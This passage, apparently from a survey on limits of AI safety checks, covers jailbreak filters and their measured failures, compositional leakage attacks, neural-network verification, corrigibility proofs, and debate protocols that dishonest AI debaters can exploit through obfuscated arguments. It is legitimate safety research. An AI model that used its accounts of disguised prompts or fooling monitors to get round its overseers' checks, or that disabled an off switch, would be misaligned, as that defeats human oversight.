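One part of the argument does apply to honest chatbots. A capable model may understand a disguised request that its small filter does not. In small experiments, many known jailbreak prompts got past two openly available filters. Ball and colleagues also cite later work in which leading commercial chatbots complied with harmful requests that an attacker had disguised in a similar way. Better training might correct these weaknesses in particular safeguards. The theorems describe a barrier that training could not remove, but they apply only to the modified models.

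The theorem about time-lock puzzles also does not rule out a filter with as much computing power as the chatbot. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the chatbot, and the 2025 version adds that somebody would still have to align the filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an equally powerful filter might also be fooled by prompts aimed at it. These are reasons to doubt that the filter would be practical or trustworthy, but they do not show that it would fail. A model trained only to judge requests might be easier to align than one that also has to write software and carry out other tasks.

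Running a compute-heavy filter only on suspicious prompts would save money, but a filter that uses less compute would first have to decide which prompts are suspicious. This brings back the original problem, because a well-disguised harmful prompt would pass the first filter and never reach the second.

A filter that reads the chatbot's internal activity avoids this difficulty. The chatbot has to decode a hidden request to act on it, and the decoded request may be visible in that activity even though the filter had no time to decode it. The chatbot can also refuse once it has decoded the request. The chatbot in the proof complies only because its builder designed it to. A dishonest builder might also obfuscate the internal activity, but this problem does not arise when the developer is honest.

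Ball and colleagues apply their results to the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed, a system that explains the world but pursues no goals and could check the actions of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the agent. One possible answer is that people want agents to do things, and the guardrail is safer because it does not act.

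### How well deployed filters work

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its own filters, which mainly guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

The first version used separate filters for prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it needed 23.7% more computing than the unprotected chatbot and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000.

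*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later version that begins with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate filter model, which reads the prompt and answer together. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted combination of the two scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with a billion queries a day would still refuse 500,000 of them.

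Anthropic puts the extra computation for this version at roughly 1%. The probe adds very little because it reuses what the chatbot has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the separate filter, so the two work better together than either alone.

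To test four designs, the company offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing for the filter, relative to the first design |
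|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. Little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% comes from the probe, since the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

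A low success rate per attempt also doesn't guarantee safety against attackers, because they can reuse any method that works. No tester found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions under the final design. But experts working outside the reward scheme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

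Imperfect filters can still reduce the harm attackers do, because attackers who get past them may receive much worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising requests and answers, both of which had worked against the first design. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 49% and 32.3% when using these methods. The researchers warn that the large difference between the two methods suggests someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

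These measurements are compatible with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee for every possible model but do not predict how often a given filter will fail. They also partly support the practical advice of Ball and colleagues, since the design that uses the least compute of the four depends on access to the model's internals. However, more capable models need stronger protection. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

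### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a company's chatbot must not reveal which of 1,024 employees is about to lose their job. A filter blocks every answer that contains the name but allows general questions, such as whether the person works on the third floor. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the list, so ten harmless answers can identify the employee.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that the same problem affects any filter that judges answers one at a time. Malicious software, for example, can consist of functions that each have legitimate uses. Someone who knows how the functions fit together can ask for them in separate conversations, and every answer will be acceptable on its own.

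Somebody planning a move of desks and somebody trying to identify the employee might ask the question about the third floor in the same words, so more computing power does not help the filter tell them apart. This barrier is statistical and does not depend on a computational hardness assumption.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns. If the attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer rises from p to q, the leakage is

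q log₂(q/p).

A rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.9 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03 bits, although both are ninefold. When there are several forbidden answers, the measure sums the leakage for each and averages over the replies the chatbot might give. In the employee example, each yes-or-no answer leaks one bit, and ten answers leak ten bits.

They prove that if a filter limits the leakage from each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are linked only through the information the filter protects. In that case, a developer who wants to limit the total leakage to one bit over 100 questions can set ε to 0.01 bits.

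A simple filter can meet this limit by randomly withholding answers. If an answer would leak one bit, the filter passes it on with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns an empty reply. But an honest manager who asks the same question also gets an answer only 1% of the time, so the chatbot loses 99% of its usefulness for that question.

More sophisticated filters also face a trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn through any filter that keeps leakage below ε. The limit is ε plus two terms, one for how far the user's subject differs from the forbidden one and one for information that points to permitted conclusions. Questions about baking bread can therefore get full answers, but a vaccine researcher whose work overlaps with forbidden knowledge about viruses may lose a lot of useful information.

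The 2023 paper also contains a result that resembles the one-time pad. Suppose a user might know any code, and the chatbot can write its answers in that code. Any harmless text could then be a harmful text in disguise, so a filter that checks only the answer must allow everything or block everything. The result is correct but assumes the filter has very little information. If the user explains the code in the prompt, a filter that checks the whole exchange might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues add that judging programs by what they do is undecidable in general.

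They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. With a record of a user's earlier questions, a filter could detect the ninth question about the same employee, and if it also had the user's job title, it could allow an answer to the head of personnel. But a user can open several accounts or put some of the questions to another company's chatbot, and no single developer would then see all of them.

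## Proving properties of a trained network

Filters and tests check a model's behaviour only on particular inputs. A developer who has the weights can try to prove that the network has a stated property on every input in some set. Verification is then limited only by computing power, and it can take seconds or require more computation than any computer could supply.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

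Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. A property of behaviour, such as never deleting a file, depends only on what a program does with its inputs. Having fewer than 100 lines is a property of the program's text instead, and is easy to check.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program M, one could write a new program that simulates M and deletes a real file if the simulation stops. Running the checker on the new program would then reveal whether M stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

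Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, so certifying that the program never performs the operation means proving the conjecture.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to certify. The theorem also does not apply to a trained network running on its own. An image classifier performs the same fixed sequence of calculations on every input and then stops, so a computer with unlimited time and memory could settle any question about its answers by trying every image. The same method would work for a chatbot with a limit on the length of its prompts and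 answers. The theorem becomes relevant when an AI system can write programs and run them with no limit on time or memory.

With a time limit of T steps, the problem becomes decidable but can still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle considers a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finished well before T steps, the program would have time to make the verdict wrong. A checker that is always right therefore needs roughly T steps on some programs, about as long as running them. A faster checker must give wrong answers or no answer in some cases.

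Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a simple language, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. Running the longest ones for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among them, but running them for 128 steps missed none.

### Turning a puzzle into a network

Running a neural network on one input is quick, but proving a property is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. Most research on verification concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its total input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. With a fixed set of units on and the rest off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find its largest and smallest values. But 50 units allow 2^50 on/off patterns, or about 10^15, though some may never occur.

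Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that violates a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that its solutions are themselves quick to check, in this case by running the network once. The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose a host wants to invite Ann or Bob but not both. Let a and b be numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for none, and consider a network that outputs

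max(0, 1 − a − b) + max(0, a + b − 1) + min(a, 1 − a) + min(b, 1 − b).

The term max(0, 1 − a − b) equals 1 if the host invites neither, and max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 if the host invites both. The "min" terms are zero only when a and b are whole numbers, which rules out fractional values such as a = 1/2. ReLU units can compute these terms because min(a, 1 − a) equals a − max(0, 2a − 1). The claim "the output is always above zero" is false for this network, and any counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0, solves the puzzle.

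Larger puzzles work the same way, with one unit for each condition and two for each variable. If a puzzle has no solution, the output is at least 1 everywhere, so letting the verifier be slightly inaccurate does not make the problem easier. A method that efficiently verified every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle efficiently, which would mean that P equals NP.

### Inputs of any length

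Language models add another difficulty, because prompts vary in length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with "unique hard attention", where each position in the text draws information only from the highest-scoring position instead of from a weighted mixture. The paper examines whether such a transformer accepts any text at all. If "accept" stands for giving a forbidden answer, the model is safe exactly when it accepts no text.

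They proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whereas NP-hardness would rule out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

The result holds because a small transformer can accept only very long texts. For example, it can accept only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, by checking that each number is one more than the last. With four binary digits, the text must contain 16 numbers. With 40 digits, it must contain about a trillion, but the transformer is hardly any larger. In a more elaborate version of this idea, the shortest accepted text has around 2^(2^N) symbols, while the size of the transformer grows only as a fixed power of N. For N = 10, the text has about 10^308 symbols, ignoring constants.

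No real model processes texts that long. With a fixed and manageable limit on length, a counterexample is again quick to check, and the search for one is again in NP. The EXPSPACE theorem does not show that proving a property of every prompt of up to a million tokens is infeasible, though it may well be.

| What the verifier must decide | Worst-case difficulty | Would unlimited computing settle it? | Unproved assumption |
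|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a program ever breaks a rule | Undecidable | No | None |
| Whether a program breaks a rule within T steps | About T steps | Yes | None |
| Whether a ReLU network breaks a rule on some input in a given range | No polynomial-time method | Yes | P ≠ NP |
| Whether a hard-attention transformer accepts a text of any length | No polynomial-time method | Yes | None |

### What verifiers can do now

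An annual competition shows how well practical verification tools perform. In each task, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample or stop without an answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results.

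The best tools start from the permitted range of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's total. A unit whose total must lie between 2 and 5 is always on. Only units whose range includes zero are in doubt. If the range for the output is narrow enough, the property is proved. Otherwise the tool picks a doubtful unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases with narrower ranges, and continues until it has settled every case or run out of time. A network of 300 units has about 10^90 on/off patterns, but if 280 of the units are never in doubt, only about a million remain.

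The main track had 3,373 tasks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The people who set the tasks chose networks and properties that were worth attempting within the time limits, so a score of 94% does not show that verifiers can handle 94% of all networks, though they also removed some tasks that simple methods could solve. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 weights and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The benchmark's designers cut the number of layers because transformers are so hard to verify.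 Llama Guard 4, which is small for a language model, has more than 150,000 times as many weights as the largest of these transformers.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from image classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images per network. The CIFAR-10 results show what developers give up to make a network provable.

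| CIFAR-10 network | Largest change to each number | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct under every permitted change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

For changes of up to 8/255, the networks with proofs are much less accurate than the leading network on RobustBench, which withstands known attacks on about 74% of images. At most about 37% of their answers could be provably robust. For changes of up to 2/255, the wider network is more accurate than the narrower one, but the verifier proves it robust less often. More computing might raise the wider network's proven share from 60% to as much as 75%.

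Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without a valid input to support it, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. To catch such errors, the competition includes networks built from logical puzzles whose answers are known in advance. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a proof might not hold for the running network in borderline cases.

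### Theorems stretched to cover every system

Some writers conclude from worst-case theorems that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". The computational pillar is based on a policy built from a logical formula with m variables. The policy acts safely on an input if the formula is true for that input and unsafely otherwise, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input. Checking this is coNP-complete, which is the counterpart of NP-completeness for claims that a single counterexample can refute.

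So far this is correct. Yao adds that the problem stays hard even if the verifier may tolerate some errors, and that for any sufficiently complex system this includes a tolerance of one in a billion. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, which is less than one failure among all 2^m inputs. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and then a computer can try every input, since there are at most about 540 million. For longer inputs, enough random tests without a failure can rule out an error rate of one in a billion with high confidence, however complicated the policy is.

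Yao also claims that safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so training would never find one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This can be true only of networks with no safety margin. The proof also treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so a network with some margin stays safe under every sufficiently small change, and such networks occupy a positive volume.

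Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable AI system may search for exactly those situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover the worst input. But the complexity theorem is about the networks that are hardest to verify, and Yao's argument does not show that the system will be one of them. Developers also have some choice over which networks they build.

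Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that exhaustive search could decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. The paper's impossibility claims are about guarantees that hold for all finite systems at once, and about systems that modify themselves. The main theorem about self-modifying systems is that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether its next modification will preserve a given safety property. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe through a modification.

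A system that keeps changing its behaviour can still have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose an agent rewrites its planning code every night, but all its actions pass through a fixed routine that blocks bank transfers and that the agent cannot alter. A short proof shows that the agent will never make a transfer, whatever its planning code becomes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have such a certificate. That does not follow, because proofs about many self-modifying systems can exist even though no method works for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita does mention limiting the permitted modifications as a way out, and fairly counts the limit as a sacrifice of generality.

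Another of the paper's theorems states that any verifier that examines finitely many behaviours will approve some system that misbehaves in cases the verifier did not examine. This is the familiar limit on black-box testing. A verifier that reads the code, however, can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs in a few lines.

Pérez-Acle argues more narrowly that if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval, no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Given a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program of about the same length that searches for evidence of its own approval and breaks the safety rule if it finds any. Approval would make this program unsafe, so the rulebook never approves it. The program therefore never finds such evidence and never breaks the rule, which makes it a safe program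 that the rulebook fails to approve. The theorem applies only when programs have no time limit and the rule concerns their visible behaviour. Pérez-Acle says the theorem does not make gatekeeping hopeless or give a probability of harm.

Großmann gathers several of these results, including Yao's, under the heading that alignment is not solvable, but adds that they are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The theorems support the more modest conclusion that there is no general procedure for certifying arbitrary AI systems in open-ended use.

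### Building systems that can be verified

Developers do not need a general procedure if they can choose what to build. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme for "guaranteed safe AI" with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, in the model, the AI system meets the specification.

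In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed a related answer to Rice's theorem, in which developers assemble AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned and make sure that the systems always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite system does not cover the system it turns into. A developer can deal with this by stopping the system after each modification and proving the new version safe before it runs, although the wait may be long. The computation needed for the proof is a more serious problem, since a ReLU network can be infeasible to check even though it always halts.

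The verification competition includes tasks that resemble small versions of Dalrymple's scheme. In one, a network controls a simulated drone, a second network models how the drone moves, and the verifier has to prove that the controller keeps the drone stable in that model. Other tasks cover control problems with two to six variables, such as position and speed, and require an invariant, which is a set of states that are all acceptable and that the system never leaves in a single step. If the verifier proves both properties, a system that starts in the set stays acceptable for ever. A finite calculation can thus give a guarantee with no time limit. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the method need not work for every system.

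Verification also becomes easier if the verifier may answer "don't know". SuperSimple, a basic tool in the competition, looks for a counterexample, tries to calculate a good enough range, and gives up if neither works. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 tasks. Part of the Linux operating system similarly accepts an extension only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that a verifier with this freedom can succeed whenever some checkable list contains every program it must accept and none that it must reject. However, this approach can reject many safe programs. In an experiment with tiny machines, a rule that accepted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 72% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47% of those with five.

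Another option is to prove a weaker property. Most of the image tasks require proof only that the classifier's answer is stable around one photograph, not around every possible photograph. Sometimes rewording the requirement is enough. "Never sends data without permission" is a claim about everything a program might do, whereas "published a signed statement before its first action" can be verified from one page of the program's log. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this second form where possible, though the reworded requirement may give less protection.

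Finally, a program's supplier can include the proof with it, an arrangement called proof-carrying code. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The supplier still has to find it, and for some true statements about ReLU networks every proof is infeasibly long, unless coNP equals NP. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. These proofs would also protect users from bugs in the verifiers.

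### Corrigibility for a limited time

Nayebi's work on corrigibility combines several of these escapes. A corrigible AI system accepts correction. It defers to people, keeps its off switch working, and does not manipulate anyone into pressing the switch or leaving it alone. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* shows, by a simple reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will always remain corrigible. However, Nayebi also proves that a randomised algorithm can check safety over any fixed number of steps in polynomial time.

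If the starting point is fixed and nothing is random, a checker can simply run the agent for that many steps. Covering every possible starting point exactly would bring back the NP-hard search, so a fast randomised check has to allow for rare failures. An agent that waits to misbehave until just after the last step will also pass. Nayebi therefore suggests checking repeatedly, one short period at a time, but the risk accumulates. If each check leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure in the period it covers, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 periods could be as high as 63%.

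Nayebi also designs an agent for which corrigibility can be proved in advance. If an agent maximises a single unrestricted reward, a large enough gain on its task can outweigh any penalty for disabling the off switch. Nayebi's agent has five scores, in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. It considers the task only when choosing among actions that tie on the four safety scores. Nayebi proves that this agent's best policy is corrigible in a mathematical game about an off switch where the players have incomplete information. This remains true over many steps, and if the agent learns or plans imperfectly, the probability of failure grows only in proportion to the errors.

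A commenter on the post doubted that strict priorities work in practice. If an action is even one in a trillion more likely to satisfy the top score, the agent must choose it, however badly the task suffers, so the lower scores would hardly ever count. Nayebi replied that the safety scores depend only on the current step, for example whether the agent waited for approval, and not on long-range forecasts. The commenter accepted this for the mathematical agent, but noted that someone still has to build a real AI system that treats its safety scores this way. The theorem assumes an agent that has these five scores and comes close to maximising them. Current tools cannot verify that a large trained network is such an agent.

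### When the property misses the harm

A system can have a mathematically proven property and still do harm. In the drone task, the second network only approximates how a drone moves, so a proof of stability does not cover a gust of wind that the approximation leaves out.

The competition's language tasks have a similar gap. They use small classifiers for safety-related questions, such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the smallest box that contains all these lists. A user may choose a rewording that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

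More computing power would not close these gaps, because the missing information is about the world. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless by any rule the company could write today, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a similar interaction. Writing the specification also requires knowing what people want, which their behaviour alone cannot reveal.

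In Dalrymple's scheme, the proof holds only as long as the world model is accurate, which is an empirical question. Without further assumptions, showing by observation that the world model almost never goes wrong takes as many hours as showing directly that the system almost never goes wrong.

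## Checking a stronger system with a weaker one

Finding a proof or an answer often takes much more computation than checking one. A user with little computing power can therefore sometimes leave the search to a more powerful helper, even one that may lie, and check the result.

Suppose a cloud service multiplies two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, A and B, and returns the answer C. The schoolbook method takes 10,000 multiplications for each of the 100 million entries, or 10^12 in total. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the answer. The user picks a column r of 10,000 random zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and compares the two. Each round of this check takes three matrix-by-column products, with 10^8 multiplications each.

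The two results always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if C has a wrong entry. Suppose the wrong entry is in the seventh column of C, and every number in r is fixed except the seventh. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in the affected row, so the gap is nonzero for at least one of the two values. Twenty rounds take 6 × 10^9 multiplications and miss a wrong answer with probability at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. This bound holds however powerful the service is, provided it can't predict r, and it needs no hardness assumption.

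### Checking by conversation

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, a general form of such checks. A powerful but possibly dishonest prover argues for a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions, usually random ones, before deciding whether to accept it. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover, however powerful, may convince it of a false one except with small probability.

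A few years later, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Solving such a problem this way may take exponential time. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

Counting is one example of how the verifier can check a stronger prover. Suppose the prover claims that a logical formula with 100 variables is true for exactly N of the 2^100 combinations of values. The prover and verifier first turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. Unlike the formula, the polynomial can also be evaluated when variables take values other than 0 and 1, such as 5 or 17.

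The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which states how the total depends on that variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to N, picks a random number for the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at that number, which becomes the new total. If N was wrong, a prover that passes the check must have sent a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the new total is almost certainly wrong too. After 100 rounds every variable has a number, so the verifier can evaluate the original polynomial itself and detect the error.

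With N = 0, this protocol checks that a formula is never true. The claim that no input makes a ReLU network break a rule can be put in the same form. Even when such a claim has no short written proof, a verifier could check it through a short exchange with a prover. But the prover may need exponential time, so the protocol helps only if some prover can do that much computation. In "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, which cover a narrower range of problems, the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in much less.

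All these methods need a mathematical description of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a language model that writes a long legal contract. Only human judgement can determine whether each passage is right, and nobody can write that judgement as a polynomial. Theorists represent such judgement by an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. IP = PSPACE does not hold in general for computations that consult an oracle. If a result depends on a million of the oracle's answers, and one wrong answer would change it, a verifier with a single prover may have to check them all.

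### Two helpers who disagree

A second helper with the opposite interest can solve this problem. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which has given the most true, useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems on these verdicts, and the trained system could then answer questions without a debate.

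Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100. A proponent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and a critic says which. The proponent then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

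Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play optimally. A judge who sees only one side's argument can settle only questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check. The result still holds when the judge consults an oracle, so it could in principle apply to human judgement. Whether debate works in practice depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

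The original version requires too much computation from the honest side. The critic can point to the false half only if it knows the true counts, and the fastest method the paper cites takes about 2^50 (roughly 10^15) steps to count the primes below 2^100. For other questions in PSPACE, the honest debater may need exponential time. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

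*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The proponent writes out every step of its argument, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the case for a contract takes a million steps, a person judges only one of them, but the debaters need to predict human judgement on all the others.

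Human judgements also vary from person to person. If the proponent predicts that 75% of people would find a flaw in a certain study, and the critic objects, the protocol puts the question to many raters and compares the result with 75%. The number of judgements needed is proportional to K², regardless of the length of the argument, where K is the sensitivity of the final result to the human answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most x, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kx.

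A number proportional to K² can still be large. Even when K = 1, the published constants give about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary. If all T steps of an argument matter, K can be as large as T, in which case the method saves nothing.

A more basic limitation is that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far longer than the AI system's computation. If its length is the square of the number of steps in that computation, a million-step computation needs a trillion-step argument. The debaters would then have to explore the argument without writing it all down, as in the prime-counting debate.

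### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can take advantage of a debate that explores only part of an argument. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each, and the proponent claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. The critic can quickly establish that x is not prime, using tests that don't need to find a factor. But the critic would have to factor x to identify the range that contains the factor, then the smaller range within it, and so on until one number is left. A critic that guessed would need to be right about 300 times in a row, with a one in ten chance each time.

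Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, though it is unrelated to the program obfuscation that can hide a backdoor. The barrier is computational, since a critic with unlimited computing power would find the error. In this example the honest side could present the fast primality test instead, but many questions have no such test. In 2020, researchers who ran debates between people about physics problems found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose error was very hard to locate. An honest argument can be just as long and complicated. In either case, a step chosen at random is almost certainly correct, so the judge cannot tell which argument to trust by checking a few steps.

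*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, as before, and an estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error. A person judges the claim that remains at the end.

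In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges the 90% as too low, and a person could check that subclaim immediately. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. To do better, it would need some information about where the factor is.

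Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator, not much more complex than the prover, whose probabilities the prover cannot on average distinguish from the truth. The estimator is guaranteed to be this simple only if each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

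### When a true argument is too delicate

An honest prover needs protection too, because an estimator could make each probability slightly too low and so cast doubt on a true conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be linked in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

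probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

Suppose an argument concludes that most of nine studies find that a drug works, because six of them do. To overturn the conclusion, at least two of the six must be wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 6ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 3ε. This argument has ρ = 3. If the conclusion instead needed all nine subclaims to be true, ρ would be 9. The conclusion could then fail with probability 9ε, since a different subclaim might be wrong each time.

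The value of ρ determines how much training the debaters need. If every claim splits into nine and the argument is five levels deep, a critic that picks subclaims at random would expose a single error about once in 9^5 (about 59,000) debates. With ρ = 3, prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after on the order of 3^5 (243) debates. The paper's 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

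The protocol rejects even a true claim if no stable argument for it is available. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it excludes most mathematical proofs, where one false step can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument.

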